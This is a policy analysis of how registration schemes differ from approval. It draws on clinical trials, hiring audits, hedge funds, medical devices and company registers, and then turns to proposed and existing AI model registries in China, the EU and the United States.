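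The FDA issued its first public notice of noncompliance in April 2021, according to CITI Program, a research training provider. This was more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, later counted five notices and still no fines, and found that the notices had been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. Five cases are very few, but if warnings work this well, the FDA has been neglecting an easy remedy. UAEM petitioned the FDA to publish its private warnings too, according to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024). The most recent public notices went to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

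Outsiders do much of the reading of registers. The Bennett Institute at Oxford University runs a public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. The tracker was still running in November 2026. The institute can use it to name sponsors that report late but has no power to fine them.

### New York's hiring law

Since 5 July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The city does not approve the software. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence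 to collect and how to interpret it.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no report is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

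This freedom also makes the published audits less informative. The audits divide each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, and a common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in 2025. The city's consumer protection agency had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years, and the city's hotline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls. Even a perfect hotline might not have produced many complaints, since rejected applicants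 seldom know whether software played a part.

### Federal inventories of AI

US federal agencies have had to publish inventories of their own AI uses since a presidential order of December 2020, which Congress later reinforced by law. An early inventory from the Department of Homeland Security left out the face-recognition system that border officers use to identify travellers. Researchers at Stanford noticed the omission because the system was already public knowledge. An obscure system's absence would have been much harder to spot.

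In December 2023, GAO reported that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but that 15 of the inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. By the end of 2024, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses. The increase could mean that agencies were using more AI, reporting it better or interpreting the definition more broadly. The total does not show how many uses are missing unless it can be compared with an independent list of systems, such as one built from purchasing records.

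### The UK company register

Britain's company register is nearly complete because a limited company does not exist until Companies House, the registrar, has registered it. Its weakness is accuracy, because for most of the registrar's history it had to accept a properly completed form without checking whether the information was true.

In 2013 a businessman, Kevin Brewer, exposed the problem by registering a company with the business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director. The authorities prosecuted Brewer in 2018, in the first successful case of its kind. The same year, the campaign group Global Witness searched the register's data on company owners and found about 4,000 listed as under two years old. A computer could have flagged these entries when they were submitted. As with the early checks of REACH dossiers, the registrar had checked only that the fields were filled in, not whether the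 answers made sense.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House powers, in force since March 2024, to question suspicious filings, reject them and remove false information. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity, and existing directors were given a year to do the same. These identity checks should make it much harder to appoint an invented person or use a stranger's name. But they can't show that the named person runs the company, because a criminal can pay a real person to act as a front, and they don't establish that the company's accounts are honest. The Act has therefore moved the register beyond formalities mainly in verifying identity.

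### Heart trials before and after registration

A register can also change behaviour before anyone reads it. A researcher who measures many outcomes may find a benefit in one by luck, and can then present it as the main result. With five unrelated outcomes and the usual 5 percent threshold, a useless drug has a 23 percent chance of appearing to have some effect. If researchers must publicly declare the main outcome before the trial, they can no longer choose it after seeing the results.

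Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. None of those 30 had been registered in advance. All 25 later trials had been, and two (8 percent) found a benefit.

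Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- **Tougher comparisons.** New drugs look worse against an effective treatment than against a placebo, but the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60 percent before, 64 percent after).
- **Industry money.** Companies helped pay for 23 of the 25 later trials or supplied the drugs, which should have favoured positive results.
- **Unpublished failures.** Researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, so hidden failures could not account for much of the early success.
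- **Weaker new drugs.** Nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied.
- **Better ordinary care.** As heart patients do better anyway, a new treatment has less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule this out.

The best evidence for registration comes from the later trials' results on measures they had not declared as their main outcome. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. If none of these was among the two trials that succeeded on their declared measure, researchers free to choose their outcome could have claimed success in 14 trials, or 56 percent, almost exactly the earlier rate.

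A change in the outcomes measured does not explain the fall either. About half of the early trials measured indirect signs, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival, and only four of the later trials did. But among the trials that measured illness or death, 7 of 14 early ones showed a benefit, against 1 of 21 later ones, by a rough sorting of Kaplan and Irvin's list.

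Still, every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. The institute, for instance, took a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show cause. Registration probably accounts for a good part of the fall, because the mechanism is simple and the twelve unclaimed successes are what it would produce, but nobody can estimate its share from these 55 trials.

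### Hedge funds that only had to disclose

*Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance* (Honigsberg, 2019) used a better natural experiment. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. The SEC required most unregistered funds to register in 2004, a court struck down the rule in 2006, and the SEC imposed registration again in 2011 under a new law.

Registration means filing a public form about the firm's managers, conflicts of interest, disciplinary record and auditor. A fund may operate without an auditor if it discloses this. Most registered funds must also follow compliance rules and accept inspections, though the SEC examined only 11 to 18 percent of advisers a year. From 2011, some firms, mainly those managing less than $150 million in US assets, only had to file the form. Honigsberg could therefore study disclosure separately from compliance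 rules and inspections.

Nobody outside a fund knows its true returns, so she looked for two suspicious patterns in funds' reported monthly returns. One was a shortage of small losses compared with small gains, which suggests that managers reported small losses as gains. (Bernard Madoff, who ran an investment fraud, reported losses in only 16 of 215 months.) The other was unusually high returns in December, as if managers had held back gains until the end of the year. She measured these patterns over 30 months before and after each change in the law, and compared the new registrants with funds that had been registered all along.

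| Funds, 2011 change | Suspicious patterns per fund, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Already registered | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Newly registered, with inspections and compliance rules | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Newly registered, disclosure only | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The funds that only had to disclose improved about as much as those facing inspection, probably because they did not want to admit publicly to having no auditor or an obscure one. Of the disclosure-only funds without an auditor, 40 percent hired one, and 42 percent of those that already had one switched. Among the new registrants, funds that hired an auditor generally improved the most and then attracted more money, which suggests that investors cared whether a fund had an auditor.

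The evidence from the first round, in 2004, is less clear. Suspicious patterns fell from 0.26 to 0.17 per fund among new registrants, but much of the estimated effect came from the comparison funds, where the number rose from 0.15 to 0.31. Honigsberg found a similar trend in funds with no connection to US regulation, which suggests market conditions caused the rise. After the 2006 court ruling, funds that left the register seemed to misreport more, but this result disappeared when she compared them with closely matched funds.

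The 2011 result also came almost entirely from the December pattern, because few funds showed the other one in those years. Both patterns are only signs of misreporting, and an honest fund can have a good December. Honigsberg found no difference between funds just above and below the $150 million threshold, but she had only 49 of them, and the margin of error was about as large as the whole effect. The study is therefore good evidence that disclosure helped, but much weaker evidence that inspections added nothing.

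Lying on the form is also a serious offence, and the SEC could investigate any fund it suspected of fraud. The study therefore supports registration backed by the threat of prosecution, rather than a bare list.

### Four conditions for a working register

The registers that changed behaviour had several things in common that the others lacked.

| Register | Known population | Who must file | User with a reason to read | Penalty in practice |
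|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart trials, before they start | Yes, from the funder's records | The researchers | Journal editors | Major journals refuse unregistered trials |
| Hedge fund disclosures | Largely | The adviser | Investors | Lost investment, prosecution for lying |
| US trial results | Yes, since 2017 | The sponsor | Doctors and researchers | Rare public notices |
| New York hiring audits | No | The employer | Applicants, who seldom know about the tool | Enforcement depends mainly on complaints |
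| Federal AI inventories | No | The agency | Auditors and researchers | Mostly embarrassment |
| UK companies before the 2023 Act | Yes | The company and its directors | Banks, police and journalists | Rare prosecutions for false filings |

All six registers meet the easiest condition, which is that whoever has the duty to file can be identified, but that is not enough on its own. An official with an independent list of who must file can see who has failed to do so. If filers decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, the official can't tell from a missing record whether someone broke the rule or wasn't covered by it. Guha and colleagues name evasion as one of the main problems an AI register would face, along with the volume of filings and coordination between agencies.

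Readers need the skill to recognise a problem as well as a reason to look. The SEC received eight complaints about Madoff and carried out two investigations and three examinations, yet it found no evidence of his fraud before he confessed in 2008.

Clinical trials offer the clearest contrast on penalties, because researchers had to register trials and report results on the same register, but the two duties were enforced differently. In the early 2000s, many major medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered in advance. A researcher who ignored the rule risked being unable to publish, even if no official brought a case. Enforcing the duty to report results was left to the FDA, which was reluctant to punish anyone, and more than a third of the trials with results due had none on the register.

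Sponsors do better when a regulator has asked for a particular study. In July 2026, RAPS reported on research into drugs that the FDA had approved on the understanding that their makers would carry out further studies. Companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten of these drugs and had published most of the results. The comparison with ordinary trials is rough, since the research counted drugs instead of trials, but the FDA knew which studies to expect, from which companies, and why it wanted them.

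A journal's refusal to publish or an investor's withdrawal can serve as a penalty in place of a fine. But if no editor or investor will impose such a penalty, a government that sets up a register has to be willing to impose penalties itself.

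## How registration comes to be mistaken for approval

A register can improve behaviour, but it can also give people confidence in products nobody has checked. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many makers of masks, gloves and tests registered with the FDA to sell in the United States. Some showed buyers an "FDA registration certificate", sometimes with the agency's logo. The FDA does not issue such certificates. *China Office Sees Increase in Use of Misleading Medical Device Registration "Certificates"* (Shaw-Dore, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that private firms produced them, in some cases as a kind of receipt.

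A shipment of devices may enter the country only if the registration and listing numbers on its papers are valid, match each other and fit the product. But anyone can look up a registration on the FDA's website, so the agency saw no purpose for a registration certificate except to imply approval. In March 2021 it asked 25 issuers of these certificates to stop, 16 of them in China and the rest in the United States.

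Some companies may have misunderstood registration themselves, though others probably did not. JD Supra's *Not Worth the Paper It's Printed On*, by lawyers who had warned clients about the certificates, says many of the product listings were also not legitimate and mainly helped companies get goods through customs.

### How false assurance arises

The certificates worked because people took an official number as a sign of approval. Even specialists can make registration sound like a level of review. *Regulatory, Legal, and Market Aspects of Smart Wearables for Cardiac Monitoring*, a journal review, says that devices can be "FDA Registered", "FDA Cleared" or "FDA Approved" depending on their risk class. In fact, makers of devices in all three classes must register. Real certificates add to the confusion, because the FDA does certify mammography centres, which may display the certificate, according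 to PolitiFact's guide *FDA regulation terminology*. The guide still carried a warning about fake device certificates in 2025.

A buyer who trusts the number may then skip their own checks. A hospital that would have asked a mask supplier for test results might accept a certificate instead. Green and Armstrong (2012) argue in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* that government involvement generally makes people less careful. They cite a study of 1,307 drivers in Washington State, in which people who bought cars with airbags and anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively, so the safety benefit was much smaller than expected. Those drivers still had the safety equipment, whereas a hospital that relies on bare registration gives up a check and gets no protection.

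Officials can make a similar mistake by assuming that a risk is being managed because it is listed. An agency can report a complete register without having made any product safer. Guha and colleagues warn that AI rules could become "window dressing", and point out that regulators may lack the authority or staff for the in-depth audits needed to check some of what developers file. The EPA kept an inventory of older chemicals for decades but required tests of very few. Weak legal powers were one reason, but the orderly inventory may also have made the neglect easier to overlook.

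People can also read too much into a missing entry. An official who searches a register for a dangerous product and finds nothing may conclude that nobody has one, when its maker has failed to file. Consumers may distrust a product that never needed an entry. When an FDA survey tested "report card" grades for the evidence behind health claims on food, the grades may have made people more sceptical of claims that carried no grade, according to The Tan Sheet's *Qualified Claims Language And Grading Confuses Consumers*.

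### Laws against implying approval

The French patent disclaimer, "without government guarantee", was an early attempt to prevent the first of these mistakes. An 1844 law set a fine of 50 to 1,000 francs for owners who advertised a patent without it. Manufacturers usually shortened the French phrase to "S.G.D.G." and stamped it on their goods beside the word for "patented". A buyer who did not know the abbreviation could easily have taken it for another honour.

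American securities law requires the cover of a prospectus to tell investors that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the securities, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The Securities Act of 1933 also forbids sellers to claim that the SEC has found a registration statement accurate.

For medical devices, the US government relies only on a ban. Under a 1977 rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number* (21 CFR 807.39), a device is misbranded, which is an offence, if any statement "creates an impression of official approval" because a company has registered or holds a registration number. The equivalent rule for blood products, *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration, validation of registration, or to registration number*, adds that registration does not mean a company may legally sell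 the product.

Until 1997, makers of high-risk devices could not mention even genuine FDA approval in their labels or advertising. Congress then lifted that restriction, according to the FDA's *Labeling Requirements*. Makers of approved devices can now mention the approval, but buyers have to distinguish a true claim of approval from a misleading claim of registration, and the two can look much alike.

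The ban is also easier to apply to a company that sells devices than to one that only issues certificates. After the FDA's letters, FDA Law Blog's *FDA Warns Against Use of Registration Certificates* (2021) called it unclear whether the agency would act against issuers who continued, or on what grounds. The ban had been in force for more than forty years when the pandemic certificates spread, so it had not stopped companies from presenting registration as approval, though nobody knows how much more common this would have been without it.

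### Whether people understand disclaimers

Dietary supplements provide the closest test of a disclaimer about government evaluation. Under a 1994 law, American supplements sold with certain health claims must carry a notice that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. A review of 11 studies found that consumers mostly ignored these notices and wrongly believed that the government vouched for the products, according to Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*. The medical marketing magazine MM+M reported that the notice did not change how safe people thought a product was, and that many dismissed it as legal protection for the company. Telling people that the FDA had approved a product did make it seem safer.

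The FDA has considered letting supplement companies print the notice less often on each label, according to HealthDay's *FDA May Reduce How Often Supplement Warnings Appear on Labels*. Critics object that this would make the notice less noticeable, but the change may matter little if most buyers already ignore it.

People also read more into vague wording than the law allows it to claim. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, showed each of 2,239 American adults one of several labels for fish oil. Among those who saw no health claim, 53.9 percent thought the product likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack. The share was 62.5 percent among those who saw the words "supports heart health", which are legally supposed to describe only the normal working of the body.

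Another group saw an FDA-allowed claim about heart disease, with small print on the back saying that the research was not conclusive. In that group, 60.3 percent expected a benefit, still more than when the label carried no claim. The comparison can't isolate the small print's effect, because the claim on the front of the label was also different.

In a second survey, Assadourian and colleagues asked about a supplement they had invented, so that nobody could have heard of it. About 40 percent of those who saw a label about the heart thought the supplement would help prevent heart attacks, compared with about 20 percent of those who saw a label about the brain. "Registered" is at least as vague as "heart health", and buyers may well fill in its meaning in the same way.

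Green and Armstrong reviewed 18 experiments on compulsory messages and concluded that the messages increased confusion in all of them. In the 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions, the messages had no effect or did harm. In their own experiment, 317 people compared advertisements from two dentists who offered implants. Only one dentist had credentials in the field, and people who saw a disclaimer required by the state of Florida were more likely to recommend the dentist without them.

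Green and Armstrong ran this experiment for a court case about the disclaimer, and they generally oppose such requirements, so a less committed team should repeat it. Their paper also cites better results for warnings about dangerous products, which increased safe behaviour by an average of 15.7 percent. A warning usually includes instructions for the reader, unlike a disclaimer, which states only what an official has not done. Strong wording may also help. According to The Tan Sheet's *Health Claims Conveying Limits To Scientific Support Evaluated In FTC Study*, a Federal Trade Commission study found that "strong" disclaimers could significantly change how much scientific support people thought a health claim had.

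There seems to be no published experiment in which people see the same device described as registered, cleared or approved and then say what they think an official did. In *Don't Let 'FDA-Approved' Or 'Patented' In Ads Give You A False Sense*, Mattioli (2024) analysed hundreds of advertisements and found that "patented" and "FDA approved" appeared most often in those for products people eat or put on their skin. One probiotic's slogan was "The proof is in the patent". Mattioli had not yet surveyed consumers, so his study is evidence of what sellers think will work, not of what buyers believe. There is good reason to expect confusion about "registered", but the evidence comes from similar words and labels.

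### When approval misleads too

People can also place too much confidence in real approval. Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 509 American internists, cardiologists and cancer doctors in *Physicians' Perspectives On FDA Regulation Of Drugs And Medical Devices*. Only 17 percent reported at least a moderate understanding of how the FDA approves devices, compared with 41 percent for drugs. Many doctors may think the evidence behind approvals is more rigorous than it is, according to UCSF Health's *Physician Survey Shows Lack of Understanding of the FDA's Approval Process*. Patients are unlikely to know what approval involves if their doctors do not.

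*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found that researchers had tested only three of the cleared devices for their effect on patients' health. The study may have missed a few trials because it relied partly on automated searches. Even so, a hospital that buys a cleared program usually can't know whether its patients will do better, however accurately the program reads a scan.

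The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) exploited a different gap. It sold breast implants across Europe with the CE mark, which makers use to declare that a product meets EU requirements. Implant makers first needed a certificate from a notified body, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which certified its quality system. But for years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after some 300,000 women worldwide had received the implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013.

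TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so the company had time to hide the unapproved gel. The certifier never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. Purchase records could have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

One of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, and in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to investigate only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The law did not require anyone to check what was inside the implant, though a patient could reasonably have thought the certificate meant someone had. Europe's newer device law requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

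### Why approval can block a lawsuit

Approval can also take away a patient's right to sue. The 1976 US medical device law bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. Injured patients usually sue under state law, and a verdict that the maker should have designed the device differently works much like a state requirement. So whether a patient can sue depends on whether the FDA had already set requirements for that device.

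Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and she blamed the lead, the wire that connects it to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead as substantially equivalent to older ones and had told the manufacturer, Medtronic, that clearance was not an endorsement of its safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue. The FDA's review for clearance took an average of 20 hours per device, compared with 1,200 hours for premarket approval, and clearance had not committed the agency to any particular design. A state court could therefore judge the design without contradicting a federal decision.

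The Court reached the opposite result in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval, which requires the company to make the device almost exactly as approved. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that a jury could not demand a safer design. Patients can still sue if a company breaks the FDA's own requirements, for example by making the device differently from the approved version.

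The majority argued that a jury sees only the injured patient, while the FDA also considers the people a device helps. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to protect patients and had not meant to deprive them of a remedy. The majority's argument is reasonable if the FDA's review is thorough and up to date, but it is weaker for faults that appear only after approval, which short trials often miss.

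The two rulings at least base legal protection on the depth of the review. By the same logic, a company that has only filed a record should get no protection from lawsuits, because no official has weighed the product's risks against its benefits.

### A public stamp for registered AI models

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments register frontier models and require businesses to check that the models they use are registered. The public could search a list of registered models, each with its own identifier. Developers would also receive digital certificates "demonstrating compliance" and a stamp or logo to show the public. The registry would not license models or require any particular safety test, so the stamp would mean only that the developer had filed the required information.

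McKernon and colleagues argue that if phone makers, search engines and software companies face fines for using an unregistered model, a developer who fails to register will lose its largest customers, and the government will need fewer inspectors to enforce registration. They compare these companies to banks that must verify their customers' identities, pharmacies that must check that a prescriber has a licence, and employers that must confirm a worker's right to work.

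This is a good argument for making buyers check the register. But the fines would punish a company for using an unregistered model, not a dangerous one, so a busy legal department may confirm the registration and feel that it has done its job.

The argument for a logo is weaker. Banks, pharmacies and employers make their checks without one. McKernon and colleagues expect the duty to work best between businesses, and they consider prosecuting ordinary users a poor use of public money. A business can search the list or check a digital certificate. The FDA's objection to registration certificates applies to a logo too, because once the information is public, a logo mostly serves to impress people who will not look it up. The proposal also cites the FDA's database of approved drugs and its premarket approval numbers as precedents, although both identify products that the agency has judged.

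People make a similar mistake about the padlock icon in web browsers. The padlock means that the connection to a website is encrypted, so outsiders can't easily read or alter what a visitor sends. A fraudulent shop can have one as easily as an honest shop. *It builds trust with the customers*, a Google study by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users. Only 11 percent gave the padlock its correct meaning and no other, and about half thought it meant that they could safely enter data on the site.

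The researchers also showed people an unfamiliar online shop, with the padlock, with a neutral settings icon in its place, or with no icon.

| Icon shown | Would probably continue with the order | Would continue, among those who mentioned the padlock or its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% |
| Neutral settings icon | 53% | 21% |
| None | 50% | 17% |

Among people who mentioned the padlock, 88 percent of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75 percent of those who understood it. The survey asked people to think about trust, so they may have noticed the icon more than they would while shopping. But von Zezschwitz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which more people clicked on fraudulent links or entered passwords on fake sites when browsers showed such signs of security. Google replaced Chrome's padlock with the neutral icon in 2023.

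These results suggest that a stamp for AI models would do what its proposers want, since people avoided the shop without a padlock. Unfortunately, it would probably also mislead, because people who distrust a product without the mark are likely to trust one that has it. A government can keep most of the benefit by giving the check to the businesses that must make it and dropping the public logo. A buyer would enter the identifier of the exact model version and get a plain answer, for example:

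| Result of the search | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Current record | "The developer filed a record for this version on 3 March and last confirmed it on 1 September. No authority has judged whether the model is safe." |
| Record out of date | "The developer has not confirmed this record on time. Ask the developer before using the model." |
| No record | "We have no record of this version. It may be exempt, or the developer may have failed to file." |

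The first answer avoids "registered", "certified" and "compliant", and puts the disclaimer in the same type as the rest. The last answer should stop buyers from assuming that a model without a record is either illegal or harmless. If an authority has tested a model, the entry could list the test, the version and the result separately, so that nobody mistakes one test for general approval.

The law should also forbid developers from using the identifier in any advertising. This ban would be easier to enforce than the device rule, because officials would not have to decide whether an advertisement created a false impression. The identifier could still appear in contracts and technical documents, where business buyers need it. The law should also state that checking the register does not replace a buyer's own safety tests or protect the buyer or developer from a lawsuit.

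The wording would need testing before anyone relied on it. In the padlock study, people felt reassured when they opened the fuller explanation behind the icon, even though it described only the connection. A regulator could randomly assign purchasing staff to see different versions of the search page, then ask them whether they may use the model and whether the government has found it safe. If staff answered the first question correctly but not the second, that version would still cause false assurance.

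## AI registration and notification rules now in law

An app that offers generative AI in China must display the name of the model it uses and that model's filing or registration number, either in a prominent place or on its product page, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The significance of the number depends on the procedure behind it, and China has three. One requires only complete papers, another requires tests and official consent, and a third lets an application rely on tests of the model it uses. The European Union, New York and California have lighter rules that don't require official consent to release a model.

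### China's algorithm register

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They cover algorithms that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter searches or assign work such as deliveries. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide by three lawyers (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a company must file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Roughly, this means the service could influence public debate or bring people together to act. In January 2023 a second regulation extended the filing duty to synthetic voices, images and video, and to the companies that supply the technology for them.

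Within ten working days of launching the service, the company files a description of the algorithm and its uses, its own risk assessment, and a text for publication. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it must explain its refusal. A late reply does not interrupt the service.

On paper this is plain registration, although these companies must also carry out a security assessment. A company that refuses to correct a violation faces only a suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000. The regulator can also cancel a filing that a company obtained with false documents.

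### Security tests for public generative AI

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services with the same attributes to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The regulator has built a separate and much heavier procedure on that requirement. This procedure is also called filing (*bei'an* in Chinese), and a company has to complete it before opening its model to the public.

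The company tests the model itself or hires someone to do it, then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with details of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. In practice, provincial officials review the papers and test the model with their own questions, and the national regulator makes the final decision.

A technical document of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, set the tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document required these results:

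| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
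| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The company must check the answers with human reviewers, keywords and a classification program, and reach 90 percent with each method. It also may not collect data from a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. The last test in the table stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions cover subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics, which a cautious developer might otherwise block entirely.

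A model can give unacceptable answers to one test question in ten and still meet the written standard, so the numerical threshold alone is not very strict. Officials who question the model themselves may demand more, and a developer can't know in advance exactly what they will ask.

This is merit review, although its name suggests record-keeping, much like the American "registration" of pesticides. Officials judge the model against a standard, and the provider cannot launch it until they approve. A provider that breaks the rules can receive a warning, an order to correct the fault and, in serious cases, an order to suspend the service.

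The standard mostly covers what the model writes. None of its thresholds measures whether the model can find flaws in software or help someone make a weapon, which are the dangers American laws emphasise. The duty to file also doesn't depend on training compute. A company can develop a very powerful model for its own use without filing, because the measures apply to services for the public in China. A filing number is therefore evidence that the regulator accepted the model's behaviour on the subjects it tested, not that the model is safe in general.

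### Registration for applications built on filed models

Many companies build applications that send users' questions to someone else's model through an API, a connection between two programs. If that model has already completed its filing, the application needs only a registration (*dengji*) with the regulator's local office.

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing and 435 applications had registered locally, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China put the totals on 31 October 2026 at 1,245 filings, an increase of two thirds, and 955 registrations, more than double the earlier figure. The pace increased during 2026. There were 48 filings and 46 registrations in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing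 information for generative AI services* (2026). In September and October there were 133 filings and 224 registrations.

These totals show that a government can review many AI services before launch. They do not show how burdensome the review is, because the notices list successes but not refusals, withdrawals or waiting times. A filing can be quite specific. Apple completed one in November to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline linked from 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), a financial news report.

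The two procedures resemble the American system for medical devices, in which one full review can support many lighter ones, and they share its weakness. Developers of an application can add instructions, documents or filters that change how the model behaves, so tests of the model may reveal little about how the application behaves. A user who sees the model's number in a tutoring app could easily think that national officials had tested the app. In the United States, sellers of medical devices may not use a registration number to suggest approval. China requires companies to display their numbers. This is easier to defend for a model that officials have tested than for an application that displays the model's number.

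By July 2026, Chinese regulators had dealt with more than 14,000 products in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That is more than six times the number of services and applications on the two official lists. The comparison is rough, since some of those products may have broken other rules or never needed to file, but it suggests that the lists cover only part of the market.

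### Notifying the European Commission of large models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The developer can do this calculation before training starts, so the Commission may learn of the model months before its release. The same model would fall well below the 10^26 threshold in New York and California.

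The developer's notification includes the information showing that the model has met the threshold. The developer can also argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk if nobody notified it of the model, or if the model is below the threshold but has similar capabilities or reach.

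The developer does not have to wait for an answer, but it must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. The report is normally due by the time the model is released. The AI Office can question the developer's reasoning, but the developer does not need its agreement to release the model.

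The Commission has much stronger powers after notification. It can demand documents, test a model through an API or by examining its source code, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall would achieve little for a model with open weights. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use that power.

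The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, though it can leave out trade secrets. Like a chemical on ECHA's register, each listed model has an identifiable company that officials can question. A model is listed because it is powerful enough to need extra care, which is almost the opposite of approval, so readers are probably less likely to mistake the listing for a safety mark. A developer might still advertise it as a sign of quality.

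### The EU database and the 2026 Digital Omnibus

A separate EU database will cover AI systems used in sensitive fields such as hiring, credit, education and policing. Most of these systems count as high-risk, regardless of model size. Before selling one, a provider must enter its name, purpose, status and instructions, and a declaration that it complies with the law. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Most of the database will be public, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a closed section.

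No official has to approve an entry. Providers of most of these systems also assess for themselves whether they comply, so the database records their own judgement. Some biometric systems need an outside certifier.

A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in one of the sensitive fields. The AI Act allows this if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for a later assessment. A program that checks whether job applications have all their attachments might qualify, but one that ranks applicants by personal traits would not, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

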